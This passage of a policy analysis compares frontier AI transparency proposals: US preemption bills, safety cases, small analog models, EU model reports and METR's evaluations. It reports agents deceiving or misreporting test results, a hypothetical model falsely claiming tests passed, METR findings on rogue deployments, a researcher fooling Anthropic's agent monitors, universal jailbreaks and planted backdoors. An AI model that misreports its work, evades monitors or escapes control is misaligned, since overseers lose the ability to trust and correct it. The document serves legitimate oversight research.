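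Preemption has changed with each version of the bill. Obernolte and Trahan began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. Saxena adds that the ban was not limited to laws on catastrophic risk and would have covered a California law on summaries of training data. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter of protest from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called tying states' hands "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers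 Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The sponsors then split up the draft, and its rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act. The bill narrows the draft's preemption of state law to three subjects but removes the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that the June draft had given no federal agency a veto over releases.

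Trahan's new version would go much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the outline she released on November 19 includes "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text has not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

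Those last duties could matter a great deal in the coding case if the company uses its model to write and test code for the next one. A false report that the code passed its tests could then hide a fault in the new model. The 12% figure would be evidence of how reliable the company's own research is, and a well-drafted clause could require the company to disclose it even if nobody had classed misreporting as a catastrophic risk.

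Industry argues for a single federal standard on the grounds that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent requirements cost smaller businesses the most. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the sponsors name only three laws and New York copied much of its text from California.

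Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A federal floor would at least let a state ask for the rate and sample size that the federal text omits. It would also invite lawsuits over which laws are "more protective". If a state required companies to publish every deception result but no audits, a court would have to decide whether that law protected the public more or less than the federal one.

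### What the companies want

In July 2025, before the FRONTIER Act existed, Anthropic proposed federal disclosure rules that would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a system card summarising their tests, the results and the safeguards. These rules are close to what SB 53 now requires and would produce a similarly loose account of the 12%.

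In June 2026 Anthropic went further, calling on Congress in a new framework to require independent testing and let the government block dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). By October it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. A company spokesperson said that developers would have to "be transparent to the public about their findings", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. Whether developers would have to publish the 12% depends on how much detail a transparency report must contain.

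Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. If so, a company could avoid an evaluator that asked for the coding transcripts. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

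OpenAI proposed a different route, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's safety institute, and have it measure recursive self-improvement. Illinois-style audits would apply nationally, but the public would learn no more about the 12% than it already does under those state laws.

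Less is known about the talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar than about the other federal proposals. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reported in July that the three had nearly agreed on a bill before disagreements with Anthropic held it up. Anthropic reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. This account is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources.

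| Proposal | To the public | To the federal government | To outside assessors | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, transparency reports, redacted audit reports | Incidents, internal-use summaries, unredacted copies | All material reasonably necessary for the audit | Overrides them |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Adds disclosure about self-improvement | Expands incident reporting | Adds audits of self-improvement | Keeps the more protective ones |
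| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frameworks, transparency reports | Incidents; evaluators also report imminent risks | Periodic evaluation of the company and its models | Overrides them |
| OpenAI's framework, 2026 | What the three state laws require | State-style incident reports, plus more testing by CAISI | Audits on the Illinois model | Copies them, then overrides the states |

### Do large developers gain from these rules?

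When a large company asks for regulation, its competitors tend to suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The usual worry is that fixed costs burden smaller companies more. If writing a framework, paying auditors and filing reports cost $10 million a year, the total over three years would be 3% of the AI spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but 0.3% for one that spends $10 billion.

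Supporters answer that the thresholds exclude small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and not on startups. This is mostly persuasive, because a company below the $1 billion line would not need a framework or an annual audit. But it would still have to produce transparency and incident reports if it trained a large enough model, and it would face the daily penalties, whereas SB 53 fines only large developers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a cheap but dangerous model might also escape the rules.

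Another version of the objection is that large developers want undemanding rules that also prevent stricter ones, and the thresholds do not address this. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A federal law that did the same and preempted the states would require little change from those companies and protect them from any further requirements California might adopt. OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's October draft both fit this description fairly well.

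The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. It reportedly insisted on public risk disclosure in the Senate talks, and in June it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But it also had reason to fear arbitrary enforcement, because the Pentagon banned the company in February and the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

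None of the disclosure rules in these proposals would require a developer to publish a safety technique in enough detail for a competitor to use it. Smaller competitors would gain the most from such a requirement because they can least afford to repeat the research. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff address sharing between developers in a separate antitrust proposal.

### After the midterm elections

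In September the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was considering proceeding with her rewrite without him because he had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

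Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That helps Trahan's version and makes a complete override of state law less likely. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority, so reviving their Senate bill will be harder. Anthropic's proposal was still in November what Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) called "an early, private draft". OpenAI's proposal is a policy framework rather than a bill.

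Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and Democrats could not reach that alone. In February the White House told Utah's legislature that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

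## Mandatory safety cases and small open research models

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly ask companies for summaries. Three proposals from researchers and policy analysts would give outsiders more to examine. One would have companies publish their full argument that a model is safe. Another would make them release a small model related to each large one for anyone to study. The third sets standards for the evidence behind a safety claim and for who can see it.

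### Publishing the argument for safety

In October 2024, a few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about the bill published four proposals they both supported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) calls for companies to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish their safety cases, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could require these steps, or companies could adopt them voluntarily.

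Developers often call the document that sets out a model's goals and principles a model specification. Suppose the specification in the coding case required the model to report test results truthfully. Customers would know that a false report was a fault, not a design choice, and could collect examples, but they would not know that false reports occur in 12% of tasks.

Two later drafts take up this idea. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote a model statute that would require developers of widely used language models to publish a specification (Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*). *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter post that introduced the draft, explains that a company whose research spending passed a separate threshold would have to disclose its approach to severe risks, even if it had no public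 product. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026) also refers to model specifications, in a clause on how companies describe their efforts to align a model.

A safety case is more demanding than a specification, because the company has to argue that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use and produce the evidence. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aerospace, car and offshore energy companies now use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sketches a safety case for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the system will not lead to a catastrophic impact. The case then identifies events that could make this claim false, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, or deceiving its developers about its goals. For each event, the company argues that its controls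 during development, at release and afterwards are good enough, and cites test results or other data. It also records the remaining risk and who accepted it.

A much smaller safety case for the coding model might run as follows:

- **Claim:** the model is acceptably safe as an assistant for writing business software.
- **Hazard:** it says that code passed tests it never ran, and faulty software reaches users.
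- **Control in training:** a change in training cut misreporting from 12% of tasks to 3%.
- **Control in use:** a separate program reruns the tests and catches nine in ten of the remaining false reports.
- **Remaining risk:** about 0.3% of tasks, or 3 in 1,000, which the company accepts and monitors.

An outsider could check much of this without special access. The 0.3% figure is right only if the checking program works as well on tasks where the model misreports as it does on other tasks. If the model mostly misreports when tests are hard to run, the program may fail on the same tasks, and the true figure could be close to 3%. The 30 failures in 1,000 tasks are also consistent with a true rate of roughly 2% to 4%. An outsider might also notice a missing hazard, such as the company's own staff using the model to test security software. But outsiders could not check whether the company had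 scored the tasks correctly, because the document does not include the transcripts.

Companies could redact the published version to protect intellectual property, and they would probably cut the details of the training change first. The 12% figure might not appear either. The foundation asks companies to explain how their models will follow the intended principles, "or at least" why they won't cause a catastrophe. The first explanation would cover honesty about software tests if the specification did. If only the second were required, the company could treat the 12% as an ordinary product fault and leave it out, as it could under SB 53.

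Companies will also worry about lawsuits. Joshua Levine, the foundation's director of technology and statecraft, said a 2026 federal transparency bill seemed designed to create "further avenues for litigation", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. A published safety case could also lead to lawsuits, since plaintiffs could compare it with what the model did.

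### Safety cases as paperwork

British experience also shows how safety cases go wrong. In 2004 and 2005 the military outsourced the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, and in 2006 it lost a Nimrod in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the exercise had produced a great deal of paperwork stating that the aircraft was safe but had missed obvious risks. His *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) lists its faults, including excessive length, obscure language, audits that looked only at process, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. Length is still a problem elsewhere. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* says that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages and that few of the workers they protect are likely ever to read one.

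Feakins and colleagues think AI companies could repeat these mistakes. Much of the work on AI safety cases so far aims to show, once a model is finished, that tests found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but they base their argument for safety on decisions they made throughout the design. In the coding case, the 3% figure would be much more convincing with a reason to expect the training change to work on unfamiliar tasks. A safety case in the aerospace tradition would have to give that reason, so it would describe more of the method, and the company would have more to redact.

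Ryan Greenblatt objects to the safety case format itself. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that researchers who have to write a case for safety will start looking for reasons to believe it, especially if the company is likely to release the model regardless. He would rather have companies publish a risk report that collects the significant evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. A safety case for the coding model could cite only the 3%, while a risk report would also have to include the 12% if it helped readers estimate the risk, and perhaps the doubts of the engineers who found it.

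Greenblatt also has a better answer to the redaction problem. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would see what it had redacted and say publicly whether any of it was important evidence. He accepts that this would be expensive, and is open to reserving the full version for systems that can, for example, speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5.

The main argument against Greenblatt, which he sets out himself, concerns the burden of proof. When evidence is thin, people are more likely to see a reason to stop if the company has to show safety than if others have to show danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden but expects them to write bad safety cases and continue anyway. He is probably right about the foundation's version, in which no regulator has to approve the safety case. A weak one would have no legal consequence, and the public would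 benefit mainly from whatever facts it contained.

Publication does at least attract critical readers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review on LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic's 104-page first risk report for omitting some risks and suggests adding a section on "Risks Not Considered". Verification is harder to get from volunteers. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among ten gaps to address.

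### A small model for anyone to study

In October 2025, four researchers at the AI company Martian published *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that any company releasing a frontier model should also distill a much smaller model from it and release that one for experiments.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Suppose that after the words "The software tests have all", the teacher gives "passed" a 90% probability of coming next and "failed" 8%. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After a very large number of such examples, the student behaves much like the teacher and costs far less to run.

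The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) as the frontier model, or 5 billion to 50 billion for a frontier model with 1 trillion. The company would use a similar architecture and the same training data, then distil. Within one to three months of deploying the large model, it would have to publish the analog's weights, a document describing how it built the analog, a general account of the data, and the training or distillation scripts. The licence would have to let anyone use the analog for research. Releases would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory after that.

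Regulators could fine companies that did not comply, suspend their future releases or publicise the breach, and safety institutes could audit compliance reports. Upadhyay and colleagues would base enforcement on the Export Control Reform Act in the United States and the AI Act in Europe. The American basis looks doubtful because export controls let the government stop companies from sharing technology abroad, while this proposal requires a power to make them share it with everyone. Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

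They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This is also too low if companies have to train the analog on the same data as the frontier model, because training cost then rises roughly in proportion to size, as they acknowledge. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters would need roughly 0.5% to 5% of the computing, or $500,000 to $5 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Sharing data and software with the main project would not reduce this cost much, but a frontier developer could still easily afford it.

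### Whether results carry over to large models

The proposal depends on whether findings from the analog also hold for the frontier model. The best evidence in its favour comes from steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that almost eliminated it. They translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Vectors made for the larger models did at most two percentage points better. Another team moved seven vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion and got much the same effects as with vectors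 made for that model. Both experiments used less than $80 of computing.

These results are encouraging, but the models are small and close in size. The larger model was three to eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. A planted backdoor may also be easier to remove than a fault that emerges during ordinary training. Independent replication would help, because Narmeen Oozeer, who led the backdoor study, is one of the four people proposing the mandate.

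An older dispute concerns whether large models differ in kind from small ones. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Upadhyay and colleagues side with later work that found steadier growth, though they concede that some behaviours may exist only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is young. Even steady growth in average ability would not settle the question for the coding case. A small model might misreport its tests because it loses track of long tasks, and a large one because training rewarded it for appearing to succeed. Even if both misreported 12% of the time, a fix for one might not work for the other.

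Another problem is that the company would distil the model it deploys, which by then misreports 3% of the time. Outsiders would get a student of the repaired model and would never see the version with the 12% fault. The scripts would show how the company distilled the student, but not the training change that repaired the teacher. So the mandate would not disclose the company's finding or its method, though researchers might discover the remaining fault in the student, then develop and publish their own fix.

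Upadhyay and colleagues cite Meta's open LLaMA models as evidence that researchers would use a small open analog of a frontier model. Researchers have used the LLaMA models in more than 60 peer-reviewed studies to develop safety and interpretability tools. This shows demand, but also that researchers already have small open models. An analog would improve on those only to the extent that it resembled a particular frontier model, and a close resemblance would also help people who wanted to practise attacks on that model.

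### Matching disclosure to the claim

The third proposal concerns the evidence that should accompany safety claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) sets out eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could adopt. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, examined a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and he coded it alone, but his statistical upper bound of 28% for the share of papers citing such checks still suggests that they are uncommon.

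Navaie's "disclosure ladder" gives researchers four ways to release their material:

- **L0:** publish the code, the results, the tests and whatever data the law allows.
- **L1:** publish with sensitive details redacted, and log the reason.
- **L2:** share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, such as a team that will try to replicate the work.
- **L3:** announce now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and release it when the risk has fallen.

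The company in the coding case could publish both misreporting rates and the scoring code at L0, publish the transcripts at L1 with sensitive passages removed, and share the training change at L2. A vetted team could then repeat the training and check the 3% figure without rivals learning anything they could copy. Neither a published safety case nor an analog would allow that check.

How much the company must do depends on the importance of the claim. Navaie sorts claims into four tiers, and a single project can produce all of them:

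| Tier | Example from the coding case | Minimum expected |
|---|---|---|
| T0, exploratory | Models may misreport tests because training rewards apparent success | Label it as conjecture, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1, research | This model misreports results in 12% of tasks | An analysis plan, full reporting including null results, materials for replication |
| T2, safety | The training change cuts deceptive reports to 3% | Independent replication or adversarial testing, a report on attempts to break the result, an uncertainty audit, use of the ladder |
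| T3, deployment | At 3%, the model is safe to release | All eight principles, unless a documented hazard justifies an exception |

Before a company could withhold its own work as too dangerous to publish, the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to describe who might misuse it, how likely and harmful that would be, whether redaction would help, which level of the ladder applies and when to reconsider. They would sign a public log, and anyone could appeal to a new panel, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. At companies, the internal safety team could replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but T2 and T3 claims would still need a named external reviewer.

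This procedure works better for hazards than for trade secrets. Navaie wants the ladder to protect both, but a company that withholds the training change to keep its lead has no attacker to describe on the form. But he also compares AI developers to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. By that analogy, the company would publish the evidence for the 3% and could keep the training change from the public.

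None of this binds an unwilling company. Navaie recognises that a laboratory that adopted the principles on its own would pay for checks its competitors avoid. He suggests that conferences and journals make following the principles a condition of acceptance, that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims, and that regulators write similar requirements into codes of practice. Conference rules would make published papers more reliable, but a company could avoid them by not submitting its work on misreporting.

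### Relabelling research, or doing less of it

*On closed-door AI safety research* warns that a law that simply required companies to publish their "safety research" would give them a reason to relabel the work or do less of it. Some of this relabelling could be honest. The training change in the coding case makes the assistant more useful to paying customers, so its inventors could reasonably classify it as product quality work, and a regulator would struggle to prove them wrong.

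Safety cases largely avoid the relabelling problem because the duty applies to the model. If the company relies on the training change to argue that the model is safe, it has to mention the change, whichever team invented it. But a company that never ran the 1,000 coding tasks would have no 12% figure to report. Where a regulator must approve a safety case, missing evidence counts against the company, which gives it a reason to test. The foundation's proposal drops the approval requirement, which removes that incentive. Greenblatt's risk reports have a similar weakness, because a company that must disclose all significant evidence of risk may prefer not to gather any. He acknowledges that greater transparency could have this effect.

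The analog mandate handles this problem best. It applies when a company releases a frontier model, so nobody has to define safety research. A company also gains nothing by testing less, because outsiders can run their own tests. A reluctant company would instead try to make the analog uninformative, perhaps by distilling it carelessly or training it to behave unusually well. An auditor could confirm the analog's size, licence and release date, but Upadhyay and colleagues leave to future work standard measures of how closely it resembles the frontier model. A company could also avoid the mandate by keeping its most capable model for internal use.

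Navaie's tiers allow a subtler kind of relabelling. The company could present the fall from 12% to 3% as a T1 result about coding accuracy and avoid the independent testing that a T2 claim about deception requires. Navaie proposes choosing claims for outside verification by lottery, partly to stop laboratories from placing strong claims in a low tier. But as he describes it, the lottery covers only T2 and T3 claims, so it would never select one filed under T1. Classifying a claim by its use would work better. If the company cites the 3% to justify releasing the model, the claim belongs in T3 whatever the company labelled it, and Navaie's definition of that tier supports this reading. His standards would still require nothing of a company that makes no claim, so they would have more effect alongside a law that forced the company to make one by requiring a safety case.

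## Confidential reports to regulators, safety institutes and evaluators

A company unwilling to publish a change to its training might still show it to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. Under this compromise, a qualified body examines the sensitive material and the public gets a summary or a verdict. SB 53's confidential filings in California already work this way, and the auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would too. The European Union has gone further through law, and METR through negotiation with the companies.

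### What the European AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. They must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

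In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

That chapter requires a model report, which the developer must normally send to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report includes:

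- a description of the model, its training and how the company wants it to behave;
- a justification for accepting the systemic risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with an account of the tasks and the scoring;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safety measures the company has taken, and their limitations.

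This is much closer to a safety case than to a Californian transparency report. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the company in the coding case treats false test reports as evidence about loss of control, officials would see the 3% and very probably the 12%. They would also get a description of the training change, because it is a safety measure, but perhaps not in enough detail to reproduce it. As in California, a company that treats false test reports as an ordinary product fault could leave all of this out.

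The five randomly sampled transcripts are a weak check on the misreporting rate. If the model misreports in 12% of tasks, the sample has a 47% chance of including at least one false report. At 3%, the chance is 14%. Officials could still see how the company scored a few tasks, and they can ask for more samples.

The public receives far less information than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A sentence saying that further training had reduced occasional misreporting would probably meet this requirement. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires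 it.

The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A journalist could still request a model report under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but the Commission can refuse to release it to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, including the transcripts behind a test result that an official doubts. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests for documents, so public cases are a poor guide to how much it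 demands from companies.

### Access for the American and British institutes

Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute has comparable powers. Companies give them access by agreement, and the most useful results so far concern safeguards. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI let both institutes test non-public versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Government testers found several ways past these classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen the classifiers.

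This arrangement suits classifiers because the company and the government both want vulnerabilities fixed before they are published. Unflattering results are harder to handle this way. In the coding case, an institute could run the 1,000 tasks on several companies' unreleased models to find out whether the fault is common. But each company would have to agree, and one that disliked its score could refuse the next test. The AI Office is in a stronger position than an institute because it can require an evaluation, even if its testers are no better.

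### METR's questions to four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. No law required the four companies to cooperate with METR, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they use those models themselves.

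METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. The false test reports in the coding case are an example of this behaviour. METR's evidence included incidents that companies had reported to it privately, so some confidential reports did inform a public finding.

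A METR staff member who ran the process later complained about how METR had to ask its questions. It first had to plan its argument about risk, then write a questionnaire in which every question was obviously connected to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors.

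The companies could also redact what they had shared, at their own discretion. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. Once the redactions were finished, the group could talk to more people, who raised considerations it had missed. This is a good argument against long periods of secrecy, even for material that a company eventually releases.

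Narrow questions make answers easier to compare, because four companies can answer the same questionnaire, and they give company lawyers less to worry about. But in the coding case, METR would probably learn the rate of misreporting without learning what the training change was, and it might need to know that to interpret the rate. Misreporting could have fallen from 12% to 3% because the model became more honest, or because it learned to misreport in ways the scoring code did not detect. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same problem about companies' alignment benchmarks, which training may simply have taught the models to game. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

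### Evaluators inside the companies

For part of the Frontier Risk Report, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting as an AI model, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. They would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. Anthropic can read current models' reasoning, so METR thinks those models would find the same tricks very hard. Charnock and colleagues say that Rein found several new vulnerabilities. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed them, because Anthropic could not report weaknesses it did not know about.

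On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had agreed to give METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data and legally privileged information are off limits, as well as model architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, of which METR has the highest:

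| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

An evaluator's rights to speak publicly matter as much as its access. METR could say that it disagreed with a redaction without revealing the redacted text, which would alert readers to be suspicious. At the lowest level, an evaluator that found the 12% figure could not publish it unless Anthropic agreed.

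The fullest published result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. That work began before the new arrangement and is separate from it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

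METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also disclosed three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. The public had no other independent source for most of this information.

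Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

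Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious concern, since faster development elsewhere could increase the risks METR was studying. But withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell which redactions only that interest would justify. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

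If Anthropic redacts by the standard McCandlish describes, an embedded evaluator in the coding case might have to leave out the training change but should be able to publish both misreporting rates.

Access has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report alone would have provided a much weaker basis for that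 judgement.

METR's remit has had limits, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety work was dropped midway through the autumn assessment. Because the arrangement is voluntary, its scope can narrow in this way without anyone breaking a rule.

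### Models that companies use themselves

Confidential reporting matters most for models that the public cannot test. A company may use a new model for months to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models before it sells access, if it ever does. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the company. For models that reach the market, the Code of Practice calls for a description of their use in "development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal use.

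Their paper proposes a set of questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Four would come first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training software does a human expert review, and how?

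Companies would publish high-level answers and send sensitive details to regulators or evaluators. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

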